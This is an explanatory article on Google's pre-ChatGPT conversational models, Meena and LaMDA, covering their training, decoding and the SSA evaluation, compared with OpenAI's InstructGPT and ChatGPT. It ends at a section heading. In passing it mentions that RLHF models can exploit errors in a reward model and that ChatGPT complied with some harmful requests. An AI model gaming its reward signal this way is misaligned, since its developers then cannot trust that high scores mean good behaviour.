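# Google's internal language models and chatbots before ChatGPT

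## What were Google and OpenAI building before ChatGPT, and what would count as comparable?

The American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. Google had published the neural-network design that ChatGPT uses five years earlier, and by 2022 Google and its sister company DeepMind had built several large language models, including Meena, LaMDA and PaLM. Very few people outside the two companies could use them.

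OpenAI may have sped up progress in capability (what a model existing anywhere can do, released or not), or only deployment (making a model available to people outside the company that built it). Deciding which is true requires a judgement about what would have happened if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, or had never built such models at all.

### What a language model does

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of text. In pre-training, the first and largest stage of its training, developers run a huge body of text through the network, much of it from the internet. At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. The training procedure then adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers inside it, to make the text that actually came next slightly more likely. To generate text, a program picks a likely next word, adds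 it to the end and runs the network again. Developers describe a model by its number of parameters and by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that the training took. GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, has 175 billion parameters.

The standard measure of how well a language model predicts text is perplexity, and lower is better. It is e raised to the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing evenly among ten words. Adewumi, Liwicki and Liwicki (2022) note in their survey of chatbots, *State-of-the-art in Open-domain Conversational AI*, that perplexity tracks human ratings of conversation, but that very low perplexity can go with dull, repetitive text.

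A base model, one that has only been pre-trained, may have learned a lot about the world, but all it does is continue text, and the continuation often doesn't answer the user's request. OpenAI showed this in January 2022 with the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6-year-old in a few sentences." In the outputs The Decoder printed, GPT-3 continued with more requests, starting with one to explain the theory of gravity to a 6-year-old. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further, answered in one sentence that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back to Earth. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 predicts how the text would continue if it were on some random webpage. The moon landing prompt could easily come from a list of exercises, which would explain why GPT-3 added more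 of them.

### From base model to assistant

To turn a base model into an assistant that answers users' requests in conversation, developers fine-tune it, meaning they train it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. One kind of fine-tuning is instruction tuning, in which developers write many tasks as instructions and train the model on the correct responses. Google researchers did this in 2021 with FLAN, a collection of public research datasets that they rewrote as instructions. Another kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that human raters prefer.

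*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three steps OpenAI used to train InstructGPT with RLHF. A team of about 40 contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 training prompts with such answers. The contractors then ranked four to nine model outputs for each prompt in a larger set of about 33,000, and OpenAI trained a separate network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. The reward model scores each answer, and the difference between two scores represents the odds that a person would prefer one to the other. A gap of 1 means a person would prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. Finally, OpenAI used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) to adjust the fine-tuned model so that its answers to 31,000 more prompts scored higher.

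OpenAI added two safeguards to that last step. The training objective includes a penalty that grows as the model drifts from the version trained on the written answers, which limits how far it can exploit errors in the reward model. OpenAI also mixed in some of the original pre-training text, because RLHF alone had made GPT-3 worse at several reading comprehension and translation tests.

The contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. When OpenAI added worked examples to GPT-3's prompt, the figure fell to 71%. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to the full GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The prompts came mostly from OpenAI's own customers and the judges were its own hired raters, so the figures measure success at the task OpenAI had chosen. However, a second group of raters, who had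 produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that the extra training used less than 2% of the compute and data of pre-training, and describes the effect as "unlocking" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users struggled to draw out. Later evidence partly supports this. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the base and RLHF versions of GPT-4 did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions. But on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the base model was only slightly better than the older GPT-3.5, and RLHF brought a large improvement. So tuning changed more than the model's manner, though the base model already had most of the abilities that exams measure.

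### Who built what, and who could use it

Google did its language-model work in Google Research, which included a deep-learning team called Google Brain. DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, was a separate company under Google's parent, Alphabet, and built its own models. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and received a $1 billion investment from Microsoft in the summer of 2019. It trained its later models on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure.

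The table gives the main systems by the date of their announcement. The last column covers access up to the end of November 2022.

| Date | System | Developer | What it was | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Transformer | Google | Neural-network design that nearly all later language models share | Anyone, since Google published it |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI | Base model | Anyone, from the full release in November 2019 |
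| January 2020 | Meena | Google Brain | Chatbot | Google staff |
| June 2020 | GPT-3 and its API | OpenAI | Base model behind a commercial service | Developers from a waitlist; from November 2021 any developer in a supported country |
| May 2021 | LaMDA | Google | Model for open-ended conversation | Google staff, a few invited writers and, from August 2022, small groups of the public in restricted demonstrations |
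| January 2022 | InstructGPT | OpenAI | GPT-3 after tuning to follow instructions | OpenAI's API customers, who had had test versions for a year |
| April 2022 | PaLM | Google Research | Very large base model | Google staff |
| September 2022 | Sparrow | DeepMind | Chatbot with human-feedback training | DeepMind staff and the participants in its studies |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | OpenAI | Assistant in a chat window | Members of the public, free of charge |

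OpenAI limited access to GPT-2 and GPT-3 at first. It withheld the full GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, for nine months. It never published GPT-3's parameters and instead sold access through an API, which lets a customer's software send text to OpenAI's servers and receive the model's output. By March 2021, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API*, tens of thousands of developers were using the model in more than 300 apps. On 18 November 2021, OpenAI dropped the waitlist, citing progress with its safeguards (OpenAI, 2021). The general public mostly encountered GPT-3 through other companies' products, if at all.

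The API also gave OpenAI training data. Early customers seldom typed plain instructions because GPT-3 did not follow them well, so the contractors had to write the first ones themselves. From January 2021, OpenAI offered an early InstructGPT on a test page of the API. Ouyang and colleagues report that the prompts people typed there became the main source for the next round of tuning. Google's language models had no outside users on that scale. Because deployment helped OpenAI improve its assistant, it is hard to separate a model's release entirely from its quality.

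### How OpenAI made ChatGPT

ChatGPT began as a model in the GPT-3.5 series, a successor to GPT-3 that finished training in early 2022. OpenAI trained the series on text and code from before the last quarter of 2021. Its launch post (OpenAI, 2022) described the tuning as the InstructGPT method with a different way of collecting data. Human trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI added these conversations to the older InstructGPT data, which it had converted into dialogue form. To collect data for the reward model, OpenAI picked messages the model had written in chats with the trainers, generated several alternatives and had the trainers rank them. It repeated the cycle of ranking and PPO several times.

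Which GPT-3.5 model OpenAI started from is less clear. AIwire (2022) named text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had put on its API in the last days of November, but the launch post names only the series. The answer matters slightly for dating, because an earlier GPT-3.5 model, text-davinci-002, had been on the API since the spring, though OpenAI did not publicly call it GPT-3.5 until late in the year. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* quotes a blog post by the data company Scale, which says that text-davinci-002 had learned from human-written answers and high-scoring model outputs, and that only text-davinci-003 had gone through RLHF proper. Paying developers therefore had access to a model of ChatGPT's generation, without the dialogue training and the last stage of tuning, for more than half a year before the public heard of ChatGPT.

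The dialogue training visibly changed the model's answers, as an example in OpenAI's post shows. Asked about Christopher Columbus arriving in the United States in 2015, InstructGPT accepted the premise and described how excited he was, while ChatGPT pointed out that he died in 1506 and then answered hypothetically. OpenAI chose the example, so it shows the improvement at its best. The post also lists ChatGPT's faults, which included giving plausible but false answers, being wordy, guessing what ambiguous questions meant, and complying with some harmful requests.

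ChatGPT's other novelty was that people could use it without programming or skill in writing prompts, and for free during what OpenAI called a research preview. By 1 February 2023, millions of people had tried it, O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press in *Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle*.

### Three things "comparable" can mean

Claims that Google "already had" ChatGPT, or was years from having it, often depend on whether the speaker means an equally able base model, an equally well-tuned assistant or a product that a company could serve to millions of people.

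Two base models are comparable if they predict text equally well and score equally well on tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding when given a few examples. Money and engineering account for much of this performance. According to the GPT-4 report, researchers expect the final loss of a well-trained model (the average error that pre-training reduces, and whose exponential is perplexity) to follow a power law in training compute, L(C) = aC^b + c, where a, b and c are constants. OpenAI fitted this curve to much smaller models and accurately predicted GPT-4's loss. A rival with similar data, methods and compute should therefore reach a similar loss, whether or not it has released a chatbot.

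Two assistants are comparable if people like their answers to the same requests about equally. Neither a strong base model nor instruction tuning guarantees this. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from Google's FLAN collection and compared it with InstructGPT. Raters preferred InstructGPT 78% of the time. They attributed this to FLAN's research datasets, which were heavy in classification and question answering. Those tasks made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The test favoured OpenAI, whose contractors judged the answers on prompts of the kind InstructGPT had trained on, and it did not include LaMDA, which Google tuned for conversation by other means. Still, it shows that a laboratory could have a powerful model and a published tuning method and be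 some way short of a good assistant. The shortfall was mostly in human data and knowledge of what users ask for, not compute, so a well-funded laboratory could probably close it in much less time than it takes to build a new base model.

Comparisons by people who had used both companies' systems before 2023 are rare. One comes from the novelist Robin Sloan, whom Google invited to test a writing tool derived from LaMDA. He told O'Brien that the tool was of little use to him, and that neither it nor ChatGPT came close to a human as a literary assistant. His is one writer's opinion, based on an unusually demanding task, so it doesn't settle which assistant was better.

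To offer a good assistant to millions of people, a company also needs enough computing hardware to answer every query at a bearable cost, filters against abuse, and an error rate it can tolerate. The tolerable error rate depends on the company. Dexter Thillien, an analyst at the Economist Intelligence Unit, told O'Brien that wrong answers are "not great for a search engine", and that ChatGPT was too inaccurate, too out of date and too expensive per query to threaten Google's search business. OpenAI released it anyway, along with a list of its faults. The fair standard for judging whether Google could have done the same is the flawed and costly service that OpenAI ran in December 2022. A chatbot reliable enough to replace Google's search results would have been much harder to build, and OpenAI had not built one either.

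## How did Meena work, and how good was it?

Google Brain announced Meena on 28 January 2020, nearly three years before ChatGPT. At the time, the best-known chatbots that could talk about any subject relied on hand-written rules, stored replies or several components joined together. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) concluded that a single neural network could do better if they made it bigger and trained it on more conversation.

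### Design and training

Meena had 2.6 billion parameters, compared with 1.5 billion in the largest GPT-2. Its network was an Evolved Transformer, a variant of the Transformer that Google researchers found through an automated search of modified designs. An encoder processed the conversation so far, and a decoder generated the reply one word fragment at a time. The decoder had 13 blocks and the encoder only one, because the team found that a stronger decoder mattered most for conversation quality. Meena reached a perplexity of 10.2, against 10.7 for the largest standard Transformer that the team trained for the same number of steps.

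The training text came from public social-media conversations, in which replies branch off a first message like a tree. Each training example was one message and up to seven turns before it on the same path through the tree. According to Adiwardana and Luong's *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (2020), Google's announcement of the system, the team chose seven turns because longer contexts take up more memory. The team removed messages that contained web addresses, came from usernames with "bot" in them, or were flagged as offensive by a commercial text classifier. That left 867 million examples with 40 billion words, or 341 gigabytes, about 8.5 times as much text as OpenAI used for GPT-2.

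Training took 30 days on 2,048 cores of Google's TPU chips, and the network went through the dataset 164 times. Even with that much text, it began to overfit, meaning that its predictions on unseen conversations got worse while its fit to the training text improved. The team countered this by randomly switching off a tenth of certain connections during training. Meena had no later instruction tuning or RLHF, so it was in effect a base model pre-trained on chat.

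### How Meena chose a reply

A trained network only supplies probabilities for the next fragment. A separate procedure, called decoding, turns them into a reply, and Google's choice of procedure mattered a lot. Searching for the most probable reply gives dull results. When asked "Why do you like the ocean?", Meena used a standard search method and produced ten replies, all variations on either "I don't like the ocean, I love it" or "Why don't you like the ocean?"

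Google instead used a method it called sample-and-rank. The program drew 20 complete replies at random, following the network's probabilities, and kept the one the network rated most probable. Random drawing made the candidates varied, and ranking weeded out many of the bad ones. Scores were about ten points higher with 20 candidates than with one, but with 400 the replies made less sense.

A setting called temperature, T, controlled how adventurous the draws were. The program divided the network's raw score z for each fragment by T before converting the scores into probabilities:

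p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

At T = 1 the probabilities don't change, and a lower T shifts probability towards common, safe words. Google set T to 0.88, so a fragment that was originally nine times as likely as another became about twelve times as likely.

The full version of Meena drew only from the 40 most probable fragments at each step, with T back at 1. It also discarded any candidate that shared a long sequence with an earlier turn, because about a third of conversations with the plain version ended up repeating earlier turns. In one conversation, Meena answered almost everything with a variation on a joke about being "outstanding in his field". A classifier also removed candidates that might be sensitive or toxic.

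### The SSA score

To compare chatbots, Google introduced the Sensibleness and Specificity Average (SSA). Human raters first judge whether each reply makes sense in context, marking it down if it is confusing, illogical or factually wrong. If it does make sense, they judge whether it is specific to the conversation. In Google's example, someone writes "I love tennis." The reply "That's nice" is sensible but not specific, because it would fit dozens of other conversations. A reply that mentions Roger Federer is both sensible and specific. SSA is the average of the percentage of sensible replies and the percentage of specific ones.

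Google tested the score with a trivial bot that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Raters found 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a much more capable chatbot from Microsoft, so the trivial bot would have won on sensibleness alone. But none of its replies were specific, so its SSA was (70 + 0) / 2 = 35%. DialoGPT had 39% specific replies and an SSA of 51%.

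Google used this score in two tests. In the first, each chatbot responded to the same 1,477 contexts of one to three turns, and five crowd workers rated every reply. Using the same contexts makes the bots easy to compare, but the result depends on which contexts the researchers picked. In the second, people chatted with each bot about anything they liked for 14 to 28 turns, and Google collected about 100 conversations for most of the bots. The table shows the results of the second test.

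| Who was talking | SSA | How Google tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 86% | Google volunteers chatted with each other and knew their partner was human |
| Meena, full version | 79% | With the new decoding settings, repetition rule and safety classifier |
| Meena, end-to-end model | 72% | Sample-and-rank alone |
| Cleverbot | 56% | Crowd workers, as for Meena |
| Mitsuku | 56% | Volunteers used the free website version |
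| DialoGPT | 48% | Google wrote its own decoding program, as Microsoft had not released one |
| XiaoIce (Microsoft) | 31% | Volunteers chatted in Mandarin, mostly through one shared account |

The human score is below 100% mainly because people are often vague. Their replies were sensible 97% of the time and specific only 75% of the time.

### Why perplexity seemed to matter so much

The team also trained versions of Meena that differed in size, design and length of training, and compared each one's perplexity with its SSA. Versions with lower perplexity had higher SSA, and a straight-line fit accounted for 93% of the variation in SSA between versions (R² = 0.93). With the fixed contexts, R² was 0.94.

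Researchers had not expected this, because other automatic measures of dialogue had matched human judgement poorly. More pre-training generally lowers perplexity, so if conversation improves as perplexity falls, a laboratory can get a better chatbot by building a bigger model and training it on more data, without designing conversational skills by hand. Adiwardana and colleagues wrote that human-level SSA was "potentially within reach" if they could lower perplexity further. Adiwardana and Luong said Google would try to do so through better algorithms, architectures, data and compute.

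The evidence for that forecast was weaker than the R² makes it look. The line was fitted to eight versions of the model, all trained on the same social-media data, and Adiwardana and colleagues say it is unclear whether the trend would continue at lower perplexity. The end-to-end model scored 14 points below humans, and the full version closed half of that gap without any change to the network. Perplexity was a good guide to quality when everything else was fixed, but decoding and filtering could matter as much.

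### How far to trust the scores

Two raters agreed on whether a reply was sensible 76% of the time, and on whether it was specific 66% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.42 for sensibleness and 0.30 for specificity. Individual labels are therefore unreliable, but much of the noise cancels out over hundreds of replies. When Google repeated the evaluation of its best end-to-end model seven times, SSA varied by only one or two points, so the 23-point gap between Meena and the best rival is far too big to be noise.

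Bias in the set-up is a more serious worry, and most of it favoured Meena. Mitsuku had won the Loebner Prize, a contest modelled on the Turing test, five times, but its makers told Google that the website version was not the one that had competed. XiaoIce's developers said that sharing accounts and failing to reset the bot between chats hurt its replies, and that only a limited version was available. Microsoft had also designed it to keep users coming back over the long term, which SSA doesn't measure. XiaoIce's SSA of 31% was below the 35% that the "I don't know" bot got on the fixed contexts. The two figures come from different tests, but a score that low is weak evidence of how good XiaoIce was. Google disclosed all of these problems.

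Google had also invented SSA, the score on which its chatbot came first. The Register's *Google says its latest chatbot is the most human-like ever* (2020) pointed this out and recommended "a massive pinch of salt". Google partly addressed this by asking crowd workers directly whether replies looked human-like, and the results correlated very closely with SSA across chatbots (R² = 0.96). But those workers were still judging single replies to short contexts, and a reply can look human even when the conversation isn't worth having.

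### BlenderBot's comparison

Outsiders could not check the results properly. Google declined to release Meena, citing safety and bias. Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, which introduced Facebook's chatbot BlenderBot later that year, complained that Google had also withheld the fixed contexts and the exact wording of the questions to raters. They also objected that the people in Meena's conversations were Google employees who knew which bot they were talking to, since some opened with "Hi Meena!" The second objection applies to the transcripts Google published. For its main scores, Google mostly used crowd workers, though it told them they were talking to an experimental chatbot.

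Facebook used Meena's published transcripts to compare it indirectly with a model Facebook had built. That model had 2.7 billion parameters and roughly the same architecture as Meena. Facebook pre-trained it on 1.5 billion Reddit comments and fine-tuned it on small sets of conversations that showed personality, empathy and knowledge. Crowd workers then chatted with it under Google's rules. Other raters saw one of these conversations next to one of Meena's and chose which speaker they would prefer to talk to for a long time, or which sounded more human.

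| BlenderBot version | Preferred for a long conversation (BlenderBot–Meena) | Sounded more human (BlenderBot–Meena) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned, with a minimum reply length | 75–25 | 65–35 |
| The same model without a minimum length | 50–50 | 46–54 |
| 2.7 billion parameters, pre-training only | 53–47 | 56–44 |
| 9.4 billion parameters, fine-tuned, with a minimum reply length | 67–33 | 66–34 |

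BlenderBot's best version clearly beat Meena, but much of its advantage came from writing longer replies. Meena's replies averaged 10.4 word fragments. BlenderBot's averaged 21.3 when it had to meet a minimum length and 9.5 when it didn't, and without the minimum the two bots did about equally well. Fine-tuning also helped, since a model with only pre-training barely beat Meena.

The table also suggests that, despite Google's correlation, a lower perplexity doesn't always make a better chatbot. The 9.4-billion-parameter model had a lower perplexity than the 2.7-billion one (12.2 against 13.3 on Reddit text), yet raters leaned towards the smaller model, by 56 to 44, when Facebook compared them directly on engagingness. Scale may still help, since the difference in perplexity was small and the 2.7-billion model did better against Meena than a 90-million one did. But the result shows that at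 this level the choice of training data and decoding could outweigh a threefold increase in size.

Facebook's raters also compared Meena with people, using Google's transcripts of its staff chatting to each other. They preferred the human conversations 72% of the time. That gap is much wider than the seven points of SSA between Meena and humans, and I think it is a better guide to how Meena compared with a person because the raters judged whole conversations. BlenderBot's best version was almost level with the human transcripts, at 49% to 51%, but Roller and colleagues did not believe their bot was close to human. The bot's conversations started with "Hi!", lasted about 14 turns and stayed on shallow topics, so its factual errors, contradictions and poor memory rarely came up. Google had also removed some sensitive conversations from the transcripts it published, which may have affected the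 comparison.

Facebook released BlenderBot's models and code, so within the year researchers outside Google could use a small-talk chatbot at least as good as Meena, even though Google had held Meena back.

### What Meena could not do

Google built Meena for small talk. The Register noted that it was not designed to answer questions or act as a digital assistant, and Google did not test whether it could. Adiwardana and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed contexts left out basic arithmetic, such as 1+1, and factual questions, such as how fast a cheetah is.

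Meena's published conversations show that it was unreliable on facts. In one, which Google picked at random, Meena recommended the films *12 Angry Men* and *In Bruges*. Asked about the main characters, it named Kristen Stewart and Ben Affleck, who are in neither film, and then said that they were in *The Runaways*. In another, it said it lived in southern Arizona, where there was "plenty of surfing to be had". Meena learned to imitate people chatting online, so it also learned to talk about homes and hobbies it didn't have, and nothing in its training rewarded accuracy.

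Meena's design suited it only to conversation. The encoder and decoder each handled at most 128 word fragments, so it could not take in a long document or write an essay. Google had also filtered out training messages in which fewer than 70% of the characters were letters, which would have removed a lot of computer code. Meena would have been little help with drafting an email or fixing a program. GPT-3, which OpenAI offered to developers that June, had 67 times as many parameters and had learned from a much wider range of text. Invented facts were also a problem for Google's next conversational model, LaMDA.

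## How did LaMDA work, and how close was it to a finished assistant?

Google first demonstrated LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications) in May 2021 but did not publish the details until January 2022, the same month OpenAI announced InstructGPT. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, kept Meena's method of generating several replies and picking one, but also trained the model to judge the replies itself and to look up facts before answering.

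### A general language model underneath

Google built LaMDA in three sizes, with 2 billion, 8 billion and 137 billion parameters. The largest was about 50 times the size of Meena. *Deanthropomorphising NLP* (Shardlow and Przybyła, 2022), an analysis of claims that LaMDA was conscious, describes the model's architecture as similar to that of OpenAI's GPT models.

Pre-training the largest version took nearly 58 days on 1,024 TPU chips. The training text contained 1.56 trillion words, nearly 40 times as many as Meena's, and over 90% of it was in English. Half was conversations from public forums. English Wikipedia and pages about programming, such as tutorials and question-and-answer sites, each supplied an eighth, and general web pages made up the remaining quarter.

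Meena was trained only on chat, but this mixture made LaMDA a general language model before any fine-tuning. Researchers across Google used the base model for other work, including writing programs and doing tasks without worked examples, according to *LaMDA*, Google's announcement of the paper (Cheng and Thoppilan, 2022). In *Notes on Google's LaMDA paper*, the AI researcher Owain Evans expected the base model to be better than GPT-3 at conversation because so much of its text was dialogue. He also saw a drawback for a research assistant, because public chats are mostly not about research and are often unreliable.

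In transcripts that Thoppilan and colleagues published, LaMDA wrote a working Python function to reverse a string, explained the basics of JavaScript, told one short story in three languages and gave a recipe for key lime pie. Its C++ program for reversing a string was incomplete because it called a function that LaMDA never wrote. Google selected these examples, so they don't show how often LaMDA succeeded.

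### How LaMDA produced one reply

To answer a message, LaMDA generated several candidate replies, drawing each at random from the network's probabilities. When Google tested the base model alone, it drew 16 candidates and kept the one with the best score, based on the reply's probability and length. For the fine-tuned LaMDA, Google replaced that score with predictions of how human raters would judge each reply.

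The same network made those predictions, after training on examples that each contained a conversation, a reply, the name of a quality such as "sensible", "interesting" or "unsafe", and a rating of 1 or 0 based on human judgements. In Google's illustration, "not much" is a sensible reply to "What's up?" but not an interesting one. To rate how sensible a new candidate was, the program could add the word "sensible" to the end and read off the probability the network gave to a 1. The network had already processed the conversation and the candidate, so each rating required it to process only a few more word fragments.

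The program dropped any candidate whose predicted safety was below a threshold. It ranked the rest by this score:

score = 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

Suppose a user mentions a trip to Iceland in January, and two invented candidates pass the safety filter. Candidate A is "Iceland is beautiful in winter, and you might see the northern lights." Candidate B is "Pack a swimsuit, because Icelanders spend the winter outdoors in hot water." The network predicts these ratings:

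| Candidate | P(sensible) | P(specific) | P(interesting) | Score | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, northern lights | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 2.85 + 0.70 + 0.15 = 3.70 | 1.80 |
| B, swimsuit | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.80 + 0.95 + 0.80 = 3.55 | 2.35 |

LaMDA would send A. With equal weights it would have sent B, which is livelier and also good advice, but which the classifier rates as odd. Google chose the triple weight because it worked well on all its measures. The weight protects against nonsense, but it also rules out some good replies that sound strange.

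The chosen reply could still contain an invented fact, so the system treated it as a draft. Google had fine-tuned the network to read the conversation and the draft, then write either a query to a set of tools or a message to the user. The first word it generated determined whether the text went to the tools or the user. The tools were a calculator, a translator and an information retrieval system, which returned short facts or snippets of web pages with their addresses. Each query went to all three, and the network read the results before writing another query or the final reply. For example, if the draft gave the tennis player Rafael Nadal's age as 31 and the search returned 35, the network would rewrite the sentence with 35. Google capped the number of queries to prevent an endless loop.

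Thoppilan and colleagues describe the order of these steps inconsistently. Their introduction puts the fact-checking before the final ranking, while their detailed description has the network checking a single draft. Evans was unsure how the filter and the search fitted together.

One of the paper's authors asked LaMDA what it thought of the Australian sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne's work. Its draft reply praised her sculptures and added that she was one of the artists who inspired Joan Miró. That sounds plausible but can't be right, because Gascoigne had no solo exhibition until the early 1970s, and Thoppilan and colleagues date the end of Miró's career to the late 1960s. LaMDA then sent the query "Miró and Gascoigne" and got a snippet from a gallery's catalogue about how late in life she had begun to exhibit. Sending the same query again returned the next result, a passage about her practice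 of Japanese flower arrangement before she took up sculpture. The final reply dropped Miró, mentioned the flower arrangement and linked to the catalogue.

The search results neither supported nor contradicted the claim about Miró, and the network had learned to replace claims it could not support. The final reply also left out the draft's answer to the question, since it called her life inspiring but gave no opinion of the sculptures.

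The tools also helped only if the network wrote a query they could use. In another transcript, LaMDA added 1,736,271 and 284,617,183 correctly. The user then asked how many apples would be left after giving away 18,371 of 184,624. The answer is 166,253, but LaMDA replied 164,292, and then 6 when the user reworded the question. The calculator could subtract, but the network first had to turn the word problem into an arithmetic expression.

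### The human data behind it

Google collected three main sets of data from people.

To gather data on reply quality, Google had crowdworkers hold 6,400 conversations with LaMDA, and five other workers judged whether each reply was sensible, specific and interesting. Thoppilan and colleagues report that these conversations contain 121,000 turns in one place and 61,000 in another. The lower figure may count only LaMDA's turns.

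To make LaMDA safer, people held 8,000 conversations with it, totaling 48,000 turns. Some chatted normally, some raised sensitive topics and some tried to provoke it into breaking its safety rules. Three raters then checked each reply against the rules. These covered violence, slurs and conspiracy theories, but also advice about health, investments, tax and insurance, which people might well want from an assistant. In one transcript, LaMDA gave a user the current price of Ford shares but refused to say whether to buy them, however often the user insisted.

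For groundedness, crowdworkers looked up LaMDA's factual claims in 40,000 turns, using the same tools that LaMDA would have, and rewrote its replies to match what they found. They labelled the queries and rewrites in another 9,000 turns as correct or incorrect.

The human-annotated data came to less than 0.001% of the pre-training data, and fine-tuning the largest model took 36 hours on 64 chips. Google used about as much human work as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. So in early 2022, Google had enough human raters and enough computing power to train on their work. The two companies differed more in what they asked people to do.

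### What fine-tuning changed

Google tested quality on the same fixed contexts it had used for Meena. It tested safety on 1,458 turns from conversations in which people had tried to provoke the model, and groundedness on 784 turns from conversations about various topics. Cheng and Thoppilan note that Google chose the safety and groundedness tests to be especially difficult.

Among replies that make claims about the world, groundedness is the percentage whose claims are supported by authoritative sources. Informativeness is the percentage of all replies that make claims supported by such sources. All figures in the table are percentages.

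| Model | Sensible | Specific | Interesting | Safe | Grounded | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, 2 billion | 76.6 | 46.5 | 10.8 | 84.8 | 45.0 | 29.2 |
| Base model, 8 billion | 79.1 | 46.5 | 11.3 | 87.5 | 47.1 | 29.5 |
| Base model, 137 billion | 80.2 | 49.8 | 15.8 | 88.0 | 57.9 | 41.3 |
| LaMDA, 2 billion | 81.8 | 74.8 | 23.4 | 93.8 | 53.0 | 41.8 |
| LaMDA, 8 billion | 88.0 | 77.4 | 22.2 | 93.5 | 64.6 | 50.2 |
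| LaMDA, 137 billion | 92.3 | 79.0 | 25.7 | 95.2 | 73.2 | 62.3 |

Making the base model larger did little for safety. The largest had 68 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its safety score was only three points higher. Thoppilan and colleagues expected this, because pre-training teaches a model to predict text that includes both safe and unsafe examples. Sensibleness rose by less than four points over the same range, and they estimated that a base model might have to be several orders of magnitude larger than 137 billion parameters to match the fine-tuned LaMDA's sensibleness score of 92.3%. That is a long extrapolation from three models, but it counts against Google's hope, based on Meena, that a chatbot could reach human level mainly by lowering perplexity.

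The smallest fine-tuned LaMDA beat the largest base model on sensibleness, specificity, interestingness and safety. OpenAI similarly found that raters preferred a small InstructGPT to the full GPT-3. The small LaMDA did worse on groundedness, scoring 53.0% against the large base model's 57.9%. Thoppilan and colleagues suggest that larger models can memorize more uncommon facts, and that fine-tuning on conversations did not fully make up for this.

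Search was only part of the reason LaMDA became more factual. Google also tested a 137-billion-parameter version that had the quality and safety training but no training in tool use. Its groundedness was 67.9%, ten points above the base model's, and tool use added another five points. Tool use raised informativeness more, from 50.5% to 62.3%.

Dividing informativeness by groundedness gives the share of replies that made any factual claim, which was about 71% for the largest base model and 85% for LaMDA. Because LaMDA made claims more often, the share of all replies with a claim that Google's raters could not trace to a source fell only from about 30% to 23%, even with a search system attached. LaMDA cited a source in just 65% of the replies that needed one.

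Google compared LaMDA's replies with replies that crowdworkers wrote to the same contexts. LaMDA almost matched the workers on several measures and was more interesting. Thoppilan and colleagues admit that this was a weak standard because the workers had little training and no incentive to write well. The workers were still far ahead on safety. They were also far ahead on groundedness when they could use a search system, though LaMDA was more informative than workers who could not.

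These tests still evaluated one reply at a time, after at most three turns of conversation for the quality measures. They also allowed LaMDA to claim a human life, as Meena had done. Google told raters not to check statements about a persona, such as having baked three cakes last week. In published examples, the fine-tuned model described its kind father and a girl it had insulted in first grade. None of the six measures assessed whether a reply was useful to the user.

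### Mount Everest and the music recommender

Google did measure usefulness in a separate, much smaller test. It gave LaMDA two roles, as Mount Everest teaching facts about itself and as a music recommender. For the Everest role, Google used a single opening message in which LaMDA introduced itself as the mountain and invited questions. For the music role, it used a few turns of sample conversation and ranked replies with YouTube links higher. It gave the base model the same two roles for comparison.

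Crowdworkers exchanged 600 turns with the four versions, and others rated the replies. Raters counted a reply as helpful if their own search confirmed its information and they found it useful. They separately judged whether it suited the role.

| Version | Helpful | Consistent with the role |
|---|---|---|
| LaMDA as Mount Everest | 65% | 91% |
| Base model as Mount Everest | 18% | 85% |
| LaMDA as music recommender | 57% | 89% |
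| Base model as music recommender | 31% | 84% |

The base model could play a part nearly as well as LaMDA, but it wasn't very helpful in the role. When a user asked the base model, playing Mount Everest, how tall it was, it boasted of being the highest peak on Earth and told the user they were probably not worthy of knowing its height yet. LaMDA said it was over 29,000 feet above sea level.

If the turns were spread evenly, each version produced about 150, which gives a margin of error of about eight points. The gains from fine-tuning are well outside that margin, but the gap between LaMDA's two roles is not. The failures matter more for judging how finished LaMDA was. About 30% of its replies as Everest contained facts that raters could not attribute to a known source. As a music recommender, it failed to recommend any music in about 9% of replies and gave a broken link in about 7%. More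 than a third of the replies were not helpful, even though Google had chosen both subjects and they were easier than the open-ended requests a general assistant gets.

### Filtering replies versus RLHF

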